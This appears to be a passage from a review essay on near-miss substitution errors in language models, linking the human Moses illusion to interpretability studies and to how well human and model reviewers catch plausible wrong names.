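When a model gets the director of a film wrong, it usually still names someone who works in film. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose that models first settle on a kind of answer, such as a language, and then pick a specific one. To test this, they put irrelevant statements in front of incomplete factual sentences. A model completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but when the sentence followed "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", it wrote "Japanese". The answer was still a language, as the sentence required, but the irrelevant statement changed which one the model picked.

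The study combined each of about 27,600 incomplete sentences, covering 39 types of fact, with some 3,900 irrelevant statements. It tested versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia without chat training. The added statement changed the answer in 38.3% of cases for Llama-3 8B and 48.0% for Mistral 7B, but accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points.

The researchers then inspected 500 answers that had become likely only because of the added statement. Of these, 84.4% were of the right kind, 81.6% drew on something in the statement, and 71.0% had both properties. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a wrong answer to a question about languages is usually a language anyway, and about 69% of the answers would have both properties even if the two were unrelated.

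The internal evidence is stronger. In the earlier layers, the numbers at the last token favoured words naming the kind of answer, and specific answers grew stronger only from the middle layers on. In one example from Llama-3 8B, the favoured word was mostly "languages" at first, then "English", and became "Japanese" only in the last layer. The early preference for "languages" may partly reflect the incomplete sentence, which contains the word "language".

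In the later layers, an answer suggested by the sentence competed with one suggested by the irrelevant statement. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which Llama-3 had given the answer suggested by the irrelevant statement, and blocked that statement's influence on the last token in two of the model's layers. The average probability of that answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, compared with a fall of 4.5 points when they blocked two random layers. In 465 cases, the model switched to an answer suggested by the sentence.

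Larger models were no better at ignoring the statement, which determined the answer in 24% of cases for Llama-3 70B and 25% for the 8B version. Current assistants, which have had chat training and can reason before they answer, might well ignore it.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) describes another case in which a model produced the right kind of answer without the particular answer. The study used Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. When Davide and Collovà removed the part of its activity that corresponded to the correct name, the model usually failed to give the name but still wrote a suitable sentence around it. One answer stated that the *Mona Lisa* was the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The model had already written "Italian artist", so it may just have been repeating itself.

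If the model settles on the kind of answer first, that would explain why a wrong answer is so often the same kind of thing as the right one. It doesn't explain why the two are also closely related in a near-miss substitution. The cue "Honda" led to "Japanese", which has no special connection with "French". In the question about Elvis Perkins, the misleading cue would be "Elvis", which is part of the question. The same process could lead from "Elvis" to "Presley", but Cheng and colleagues tested only cues from outside the question.

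### Familiar names in the question

A model can also decline to answer, depending partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The features for unknown names also responded to altered versions of famous ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

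The researchers then strengthened the feature for unknown names, which made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this change it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

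The feature for unknown names also seems to interfere with recall. When the researchers strengthened this feature, attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to the name.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for known names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the features for known names during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

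This arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. This is a near-miss substitution, since the paper is real and in his field. Some features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

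The explanation is incomplete, though. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be very large to have any effect. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried to their satisfaction.

These features respond to the name in the question before the model starts its answer, and they affect only whether it answers. Recognising Karpathy's name can explain why the model offered a title, but not why it chose that one. Similarly, a model that recognises *Casablanca* may name a director without having learned who it was, but recognising the film doesn't explain why it would name Hitchcock rather than Wallis. The findings are therefore not evidence that models favour famous answers.

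Fame may also affect how a model stores a name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for single neurons that control what a model recalls about one person or thing, and found them more often when that person or thing was popular. Such neurons could make famous names easier to retrieve, but the finding doesn't show that a famous name displaces a less famous relative.

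Recognition can't explain the Moses illusion either, because Moses and Nixon are both famous, but people miss the error only with Moses. Recognition might still make a model less likely to object to a wrong name. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for being unable to answer are also active when the model questions a user's assumption. If a familiar name suppresses these features, it could suppress an objection as well as a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

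### A false detail in the question

Two studies of model internals come closer to the Moses question by examining false details that a model overlooks. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked two Llama-2 chat models direct questions and kept only the facts the models got right. They then put a wrong detail into a new question. For example, they asked why Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually received the 1921 prize. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true detail.

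To find the source of the errors, Yuan and colleagues replaced the wrong detail with a meaningless placeholder and measured how much each attention head contributed to the resulting difference. A few heads, mostly in the earlier layers, had far more influence than the rest. In the examples the researchers examined, these heads attended mainly to nearby words and did not connect the wrong detail with its subject. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers switched off about 1% of the heads at the wrong detail.

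| Questions | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Llama-2-7B | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Prizes | Llama-2-13B | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Films | Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Films | Llama-2-13B | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Switching off random heads made almost no difference on the film questions, so the choice of heads mattered. But switching off the selected heads may only have reduced the wrong year's influence, without making the models better at checking it against stored facts. Yuan and colleagues report no results for questions without errors, where the same change could have reduced the influence of a correct detail.

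Davide and Collovà tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, introducing a falsehood about each in five different ways. When the falsehood was a premise of a question about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four.

In 25 of 29 errors, the correct name was among the ten words that the model's activity favoured most in at least one of its later layers. Most of these 25 errors came from questions worded as if the falsehood were true. Removing the part of the activity that corresponded to the false name restored the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases, but made three answers worse. Removing a random part, or the part for an unrelated word, restored none. In at least some cases, then, the false name seems to have suppressed a correct name that was also active.

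Reder and Kusbit found something similar in people, who missed errors about facts they had just studied. In both cases, the error got through even though the right information was available. But a question about the *Mona Lisa* activates the names of several painters in Minerva's earlier layers, and Leonardo da Vinci's would naturally be one of them. His name may therefore have been active without the model having identified him as the right painter.

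A model's activity can also contain a sign of the error that has no effect on the answer. Davide and Collovà trained a classifier that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but removing the pattern it relied on restored none of the 25 right answers.

The same caution applies to the classifiers that Wagner trained. Across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, they detected false premises with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, while asking the models directly whether the premises were sound reached at most 0.67. But it isn't clear that the models normally use the information the classifiers picked up.

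### Names that trade places

A model must put one name in another's role to mistake Moses for the man on the Ark. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, made models do this by altering their internal activity. They studied 11 open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, using short descriptions of families and other relationships. For example, a model might read that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then read the same story about Daisy, Eve and Fiona in a separate run.

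The researchers then replaced the activity at Beth's name with the activity at Eve's. The model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so she had taken Beth's place in the family. If the model had stored Eve as "Daisy's daughter", it should still have connected her with Daisy.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models store who someone is separately from the role that person plays, and add the two together:

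a(n, s) ≈ φ(n) + ψ(s)

Here a is the activity at a name n with role s, φ(n) is the part that depends only on the name, and ψ(s) is the part that depends only on the role. Adding ψ(s₂) − ψ(s₁) to the activity should therefore move any name from role s₁ to role s₂. The researchers used this method to make two people in a story swap roles.

This shows how a model could put the wrong name in a role, but the Moses illusion depends on the two names being similar. If the role doesn't depend on the name, Nixon should fit it as well as Moses does. The models also handled these stories about as well when the names were random three-letter strings. The relationships came from the prompt, whereas a model learns about Noah in training. Qin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models store learned facts as attributes of the name itself, so there may be no separate role for Moses to fill.

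Some confusions between names may disappear as models improve. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" and asked who did what. To answer, a model has to connect "food" with both people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other models had difficulty, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

Bogdan and Lindsey examined Qwen3-32B's internal activity as it read lists of characters. While the model was reading about one character, its activity also contained information about the previous character's traits. The model used this information to work out who came next in the list or whether two neighbours had conflicting traits, but not to answer a direct question such as which character was tall. Even when information is present where a model needs it, the model may be able to use it for one task but not another.

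*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) is the closest internal study of competing facts from training. It examined four models that had learned inconsistent facts about the same subject, and found that the conflict often arose and was resolved in the final layers. But changing the outcome was much harder with real subjects than with invented ones. This may be partly because attention heads that dealt with only one of the competing facts were far more common for invented subjects. Simple experiments with made-up names could therefore make the way a model picks "Presley" over "Perkins" look simpler than it is.

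### How close this comes to partial match

In both the Moses illusion and the experiments with irrelevant statements, a word gets through because it names the right kind of thing. Moses is a man from the Bible, and Japanese is a language. For people, though, being the right kind of thing is only one of the shared features that count in partial match. Goliath is also a man from the Bible, yet Beucler and colleagues used him as a weak impostor.

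Models show a graded effect of this sort in the probabilities they give to words. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) compared these probabilities with the N400, a brain response that is stronger for less expected words. Models generally gave a wrong word a higher probability if it was related to the expected one, and people's N400 responses to related words were correspondingly weaker. A model may therefore give "Moses" a higher probability than "Nixon" in a sentence about the Ark. But a model can give a word a high probability without comparing it with anything in memory.

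No study of models' internals seems to have tested whether models make such a comparison and accept a name once the overlap is large enough. Yuan et al. and Davide and Collovà studied how false details take effect, but did not vary how close those details were to the truth. Cheng et al. and Qin et al. did not study overlooked errors.

A direct test would start with facts that a model gives correctly when asked, then replace the right name in questions about them with close and distant impostors. If the model works by partial match, the features that an impostor shares with the right name should predict how often the model accepts it. Researchers could then strengthen the features that distinguish the two, such as Moses's connection with the Red Sea. Kamas and colleagues found that reminding people of this connection helped them catch the error. If strengthening these features made no difference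 to a model, or made it also reject the right name, Noah, the model would probably be making its errors in some other way.

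## People who check model answers

Many organisations have someone read a model's answers before anyone relies on them. A doctor might check a drafted reply to a patient, or an editor might check a drafted biography. The reader has to notice the wrong name to stop a near-miss substitution, and experiments on the Moses illusion suggest that people often won't.

### Believing an error and failing to notice it

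A reader may approve a wrong name because they mistakenly believe it is correct. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they will approve an answer that names Sydney, however carefully they read it. They are also unlikely to feel unsure. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people's confidence in an answer depends on how many others give it rather than on whether it is correct. On questions that most people get wrong, those who give the popular wrong answer therefore tend to be more confident than those who give the right one.

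In the Moses illusion, by contrast, the reader knows the right fact but fails to use it. Marsh and Umanath (2014) call this knowledge neglect. They point out that someone reading a story is busy following the plot and characters, so comparing each detail with memory is not their main concern. The same may be true of a reviewer judging whether an answer is clear and complete.

A reviewer may also not know the fact. Someone who never learned who directed *Casablanca* can't tell from the answer alone whether Hal B. Wallis or Michael Curtiz is right. That reviewer needs an outside source, as does one with a false belief, while a reviewer who knows the fact only needs a reminder.

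It isn't clear how often people and models share false beliefs. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably pick up many popular mistakes. Psychologists have published lists of people's most common wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, and a researcher could compare these with a model's wrong answers to the same questions.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares false answers from people and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the same 212 questions. The study converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score how close each false answer was to the right one, with 1 as the closest possible match. The model's false answers scored between 0.86 and 0.96, and the human ones between 0.72 and 0.92. Automatic detectors had about as much trouble with both. But the researchers had asked Claude to make up plausible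 falsehoods, so the result doesn't show that a model's accidental errors are as close to the truth.

### From answering questions to reviewing answers

In most experiments on the Moses illusion, people answer a question that contains a wrong name. Someone reviewing a model's answer usually reads a question without errors and only has to judge the answer, which should make a wrong name in it easier to catch. In the experiments by Kamas and colleagues, people missed fewer errors when their only task was to look for them, but they also objected more often to questions without errors.

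Where the name appears in the answer probably matters too. People overlook fewer errors in the emphasised part of a sentence, and in a one-line answer such as "Hal B. Wallis directed *Casablanca*", the wrong name is the main point. In a long answer about wartime Hollywood, the same name might appear in a passing remark. That is closer to the question about the Ark, where people are thinking about the number of animals. The rates of missed errors in trivia experiments are therefore likely to be too high for short answers, but may be about right for details in long ones.

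### Reminders and payment

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people to test whether knowing to look for these errors, and having a reason to care, helps people catch them. Participants chose from a list of answers that always included "can't say" or, in later versions, "This question can't be answered in this form". The instructions explained when to choose this option, and its appearance with every question served as a reminder.

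In the first experiment, 98 students each answered 20 altered and 20 sound questions. On average, they called 7.88 of the altered questions and 2.12 of the sound ones unanswerable, which gives shares of 0.394 and 0.106. Sensitivity and criterion are therefore

d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.106) ≈ −0.27 + 1.25 = 0.98

c = −(z(0.394) + z(0.106)) / 2 ≈ 0.76

These values, which come from group averages, indicate that the students had some ability to tell altered questions from sound ones but were reluctant to reject any question. The students answered almost half of the altered questions as if nothing were wrong.

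The last two experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, others gained or lost 15 cents, and the rest received only a fixed fee. Choosing "don't know" cost nothing. The table combines both experiments, with 613 people. The counts are averages out of 20 questions, and d′ and c are calculated from those averages.

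| Payment per answer | Altered, answered as if sound | Altered, called unanswerable | Sound, called unanswerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 2.22 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.20 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

The higher payment prevented about one illusion per 20 altered questions, and sensitivity barely changed. More than half of the reduction came from people choosing "don't know" instead. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that they paid about €4 for each illusion they prevented.

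So making reviewers more accountable probably won't do much by itself. But "don't know" is more useful in a review than in a quiz, because it can prompt someone to look up the answer. An organisation could encourage reviewers to admit doubt by treating it as a good result instead of a failure to decide.

### When errors become rare

Reviewers of a good model will see few errors, which may make them worse at catching those that remain. Bottoms and colleagues varied the share of questions that contained errors and found that people caught errors better when errors were more common. In many of the trivia experiments, half of the questions were altered. A current model may make errors far less often, so its reviewers might miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

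Part of this effect could be a change in how suspicious reviewers are rather than in how well they can spot errors. Even so, an organisation could add some answers with known errors to the reviewers' work. This would keep errors from becoming too rare and let the organisation measure how many near misses each reviewer overlooks and how many correct answers they reject.

Bottoms and colleagues found that people who missed an error were more likely to give it as their own answer to a later question, even if they had known the right fact beforehand. A reviewer who approves "Wallis" as the director of *Casablanca* might therefore repeat the mistake or accept it more readily next time.

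### Print that is hard to read

Language models write fluent prose, which could make their errors harder to notice. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) propose that people take easy reading as a sign of familiarity and check familiar material less closely. They asked 32 students the question about the Ark, printing it in a clear black typeface for some and a grey script for others. With the clear type, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% with the script. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question about what swallowed Joshua, although in the Bible it is Jonah who is swallowed. The harder type reduced the share who missed the substitution from 47% to 23%.

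Later attempts to repeat the finding gave conflicting results. *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) describes a test with 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. With normal type, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% with hard-to-read type, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Song and Schwarz had warned their students that a question might contain an error, and nobody had warned the people in Boston.

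In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) kept the warning and found the effect in a small online sample. With easy-to-read type, 23 of 25 people answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 with hard-to-read type. They report a p-value of 0.04, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.08. Hard-to-read type may help people who are already looking for errors, or the early result may have been due to chance.

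Given the wider evidence, hard-to-read type would be a poor way to help reviewers. Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 experiments in which 7,367 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, in normal or hard-to-read type. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. In Song and Schwarz's first experiment, hard-to-read type reduced correct answers to a question about Switzerland that contained no error from 88% to 53%.

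Other mistakes in the text do not seem to make readers more careful either. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, added a typing error or left out a word in questions that also contained a wrong name. The three studies found no clear evidence that noticing these small errors made people read more carefully. Instead, the errors seemed to distract people from the wrong name. If reviewing works the same way, a reviewer who corrects an obvious slip in a model's answer may be more likely to overlook a wrong name beside it.

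### Specialist reviewers

Specialists know more facts and also seem better at using them. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students of biology and history to look for errors in questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were really searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later.

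But the graduate students still missed some of the wrong words, even when those words were in bold and underlined. They are unlikely to have skipped them, so highlighting the names in a model's answer would probably not be enough for a specialist either. People with decades of experience might do better, since graduate students are still learning their subject. The larger practical difficulty is that a general-purpose model answers questions on everything, and a historian who checks its answers about chemistry has no special expertise in that subject.

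### People checking text from a model

Studies of people who review AI-generated text provide more direct evidence, although most of the errors in that text are of other kinds. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care doctors in and around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

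The 20 doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to a summary by the medical information service epocrates. Thirteen to 15 of them did not deal with the errors adequately, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They were working in their own field, on a task where mistakes could harm someone. But there were only four errors, and the results don't separate doctors who overlooked an error from those who lacked the relevant fact or thought the error too minor to correct.

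People did much better with simple descriptions of pictures. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 27 people look at a picture for six seconds and then read a model's description of it, one word at a time. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error, and they judged 84.3% of all sentences correctly.

| Type of error | Correctly judged |
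|---|---|
| Wrong relation between things | 90.9% |
| Wrong object | 89.3% |
| Wrong attribute, such as a number or an action | 86.2% |

The differences between the types were not statistically significant. All three figures are higher than the overall one, which implies that people did worse on accurate sentences, rejecting about one in five. They were apparently quite suspicious, perhaps because so many of the sentences were wrong.

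Zhu and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. When people caught an error, the wrong word produced a stronger response within about a fifth of a second, which the researchers interpret as a sign of attention. Errors that people missed did not produce this response, so people seem to have failed to register them, rather than noticing them and letting them pass. However, each person missed only about seven errors on average, and those may have been the least obvious ones. The finding also fits poorly with Beucler and colleagues' observation that people who fell for the Moses illusion were less confident, which suggests that they had half-noticed a problem.

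Outside the laboratory, people seem to rely on cues that a near miss doesn't provide. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said the main sign was poor content. But a sentence that names Wallis as the director of *Casablanca* reads well and contains nothing absurd. The survey couldn't count errors that people never noticed, and one participant remarked, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

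These studies did not compare near misses with other errors, so the idea that reviewers are especially likely to overlook near misses is an inference from the trivia experiments. The inference is reasonable because closeness in meaning had a similar effect in several languages and over four decades, but the size of the effect in real reviewing is unknown. Published corrections could help to measure it. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses them to classify mistakes that writers and editors missed. An organisation that kept a similar record of corrections to its model's answers could see how many of the errors that reached users were near misses.

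### How near misses add up

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and half of the wrong ones are near misses. A reviewer overlooks 10% of ordinary errors and 50% of near misses. The number of errors left after the review is

20 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.50 = 2 + 10 = 12

If the organisation had tested this reviewer only on ordinary errors, it would expect the reviewer to miss 40 × 0.10 = 4 errors. The reviewer actually misses 12, three times as many. Near misses were half of the errors before the review but are 10 of the 12 that remain, so most of the errors that reach users are ones that users may also fail to notice.

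The assumed 50% miss rate is pessimistic for short answers. If the reviewer overlooked 30% of the near misses, 8 errors would remain, 6 of them near misses. The organisation's estimate would then be too low by half instead of two thirds. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the relevant facts. A reviewer who doesn't would miss many ordinary errors as well.

### Answering before reading

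In the second experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, participants called only about a third of the altered trivia questions unanswerable, although they usually gave the right name when asked directly. This suggests that reviewers could make better use of what they know by covering the model's answer, answering the question from memory and then comparing the two names. Someone who has just written "Curtiz" will easily see that the model wrote "Wallis".

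Kamas and colleagues found that people who had just read a wrong name sometimes gave it as their own answer, so a reviewer should answer the question before looking at the model's answer. The method takes longer than reading, and for a long answer someone would have to turn each important statement into a question. These experiments did not test the method for reviewing, but its main assumption, that people know many names they fail to use, has strong support.

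A reviewer who has already seen the name can reverse the question and ask what Wallis is known for, rather than whether Wallis directed *Casablanca*. A similar question, about which sea Moses parted, helped people catch the error about the Ark, though only in one small experiment.

Neither method helps a reviewer who doesn't know the fact. Both could do harm if the reviewer has a false belief. For example, someone who is sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney would change a correct answer of Canberra to Sydney.

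### Looking up the names

An outside source can correct both ignorance and false beliefs. Comparing answers with profiles worked very well for choices between similar scientists, with a score of 0.987. In ordinary reviewing, though, a careless search can make a near miss look correct.

A reviewer who searches for "Wallis" and *Casablanca* to check whether Wallis directed the film will find many pages that mention both, because he produced it. Accepting those pages as confirmation is the same kind of partial match as accepting Moses on the Ark. A search for Alfred Hitchcock and *Casablanca* is more likely to raise doubts, because Hitchcock had no part in the film. This kind of search is therefore better at exposing a wrong name that is merely famous than one closely related to the film.

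This quick search would still be useful. In the errors that Ni and colleagues collected from open models, the typical wrong director or performer appeared with the film or song in no more than one Wikipedia document, so most of those errors would look doubtful after a search for both names. To catch the rest, the reviewer has to leave the model's answer out of the search and look for the fact itself, such as who directed the film.

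A reviewer who doesn't have time to look up every name in 1,000 answers could start with the names that a decision depends on and with statements that assign someone a role, such as director, inventor or author. A related but wrong name is most likely to fit in statements about roles.

### A second model as the checker

A second model checks answers faster than a person, but it may be more likely to miss plausible errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged whether answers to 1,929 questions were correct. The researchers varied how plausible the wrong answers were.

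| Wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|
| The answer to a different question | 5.08 |
| On the same topic but clearly wrong | 3.07 |
| Plausible, written by GPT-4o | 2.57 |
| The model's own wrong answer | 1.78 |

The first three rows use the same questions, so differences in what the model knew can't explain why its sensitivity fell. The fall is what partial match predicts for overlooking, and it resembles the difference between Nixon and Moses. The last row is harder to interpret because the model's own wrong answers came from questions it had failed, so it may not have known enough to recognise the errors.

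A sensitivity of 2.57 is high compared with the values from the Moses experiments, but models do less well on material from actual use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real conversations. Only two found more than half of the hallucinations, and the better one found 72%. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They found 12.1% when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when told to verify the contents. With the ordinary request, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, which, like near misses, leave a sentence that looks normal.

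The models in these tests are mostly small or older, and the best current ones would probably find more errors. Better instructions might also help, but the evidence for this varies with the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on written reasoning with planted errors, and both had the most trouble finding missing steps. The following results are for models looking for missing steps, with d′ and c calculated from the reported rates.

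| Instruction | Missing steps found | Sound reasoning rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Describes the types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Asks for missing steps in particular | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Describing the types of error greatly improved sensitivity. When asked to look only for missing steps, the models found a few more of them, but mainly because they objected to half of the sound reasoning. The wording made little difference for contradictions and false statements. A wrong name is more like these than like a missing step, so adding a description of near-miss substitutions to a checker's instructions may not help much.

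False objections also create work. If a checker rejected 20% of correct answers, it would object to 192 of the 960 in the worked example. A person would then have to read all the checker's objections to find the few dozen real errors.

Another test seems to show that models can easily identify wrong names. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant errors in correct texts in four languages. Some errors replaced a name with another plausible one, others changed a relation such as the order or cause of events, and others added an unsupported statement. In English answers to questions, GPT-4o identified 96.1% of the wrong names, 86.7% of the wrong relations and 74.4% of the unsupported statements. All 14 models did best on wrong names.

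But these models saw the original text beside the altered one and only had to name the type of error. Seeing both makes a changed name easy to spot. A reviewer has no correct version to compare against, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a wrong name without the original. GPT-4o also planted the errors, which may have given it an advantage.

Near misses are also harder to classify as errors in a name or in a relation. "Wallis directed *Casablanca*" can be corrected by changing the name, to "Curtiz directed *Casablanca*", or the relation, to "Wallis produced *Casablanca*". A checker who considers only whether the names belong together will miss the error. "Hitchcock directed *Casablanca*" can't be corrected by changing the verb to another of this kind, because Hitchcock had no such role in the film.

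A second model might do better if it answered the question without seeing the first model's answer, for the same reason a person should. A program could then compare the two names and send any disagreement to a reviewer. Kalai and colleagues removed up to two thirds of some models' wrong answers by comparing two answers from the same model. A different model should catch more wrong answers if it makes different mistakes.

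Agreement between models may not show that an answer is right. Both Scientist QA and *Puzzling-Bench* had questions that every model got wrong, though difficulty or mistakes in the answer key may be part of the reason. Models that learned from similar text may also share associations, such as the one between "Elvis" and "Presley", and so agree on the same wrong name.

In the worked example, 12 errors remained after one review. Suppose a second checker overlooks the same shares of ordinary errors and near misses as the reviewer. About 5 errors will remain if its lapses are unrelated to the reviewer's, but about 10 will remain if it overlooks exactly the same near misses. An organisation can find out which case it is closer to by planting near misses and counting how many get past both checkers.
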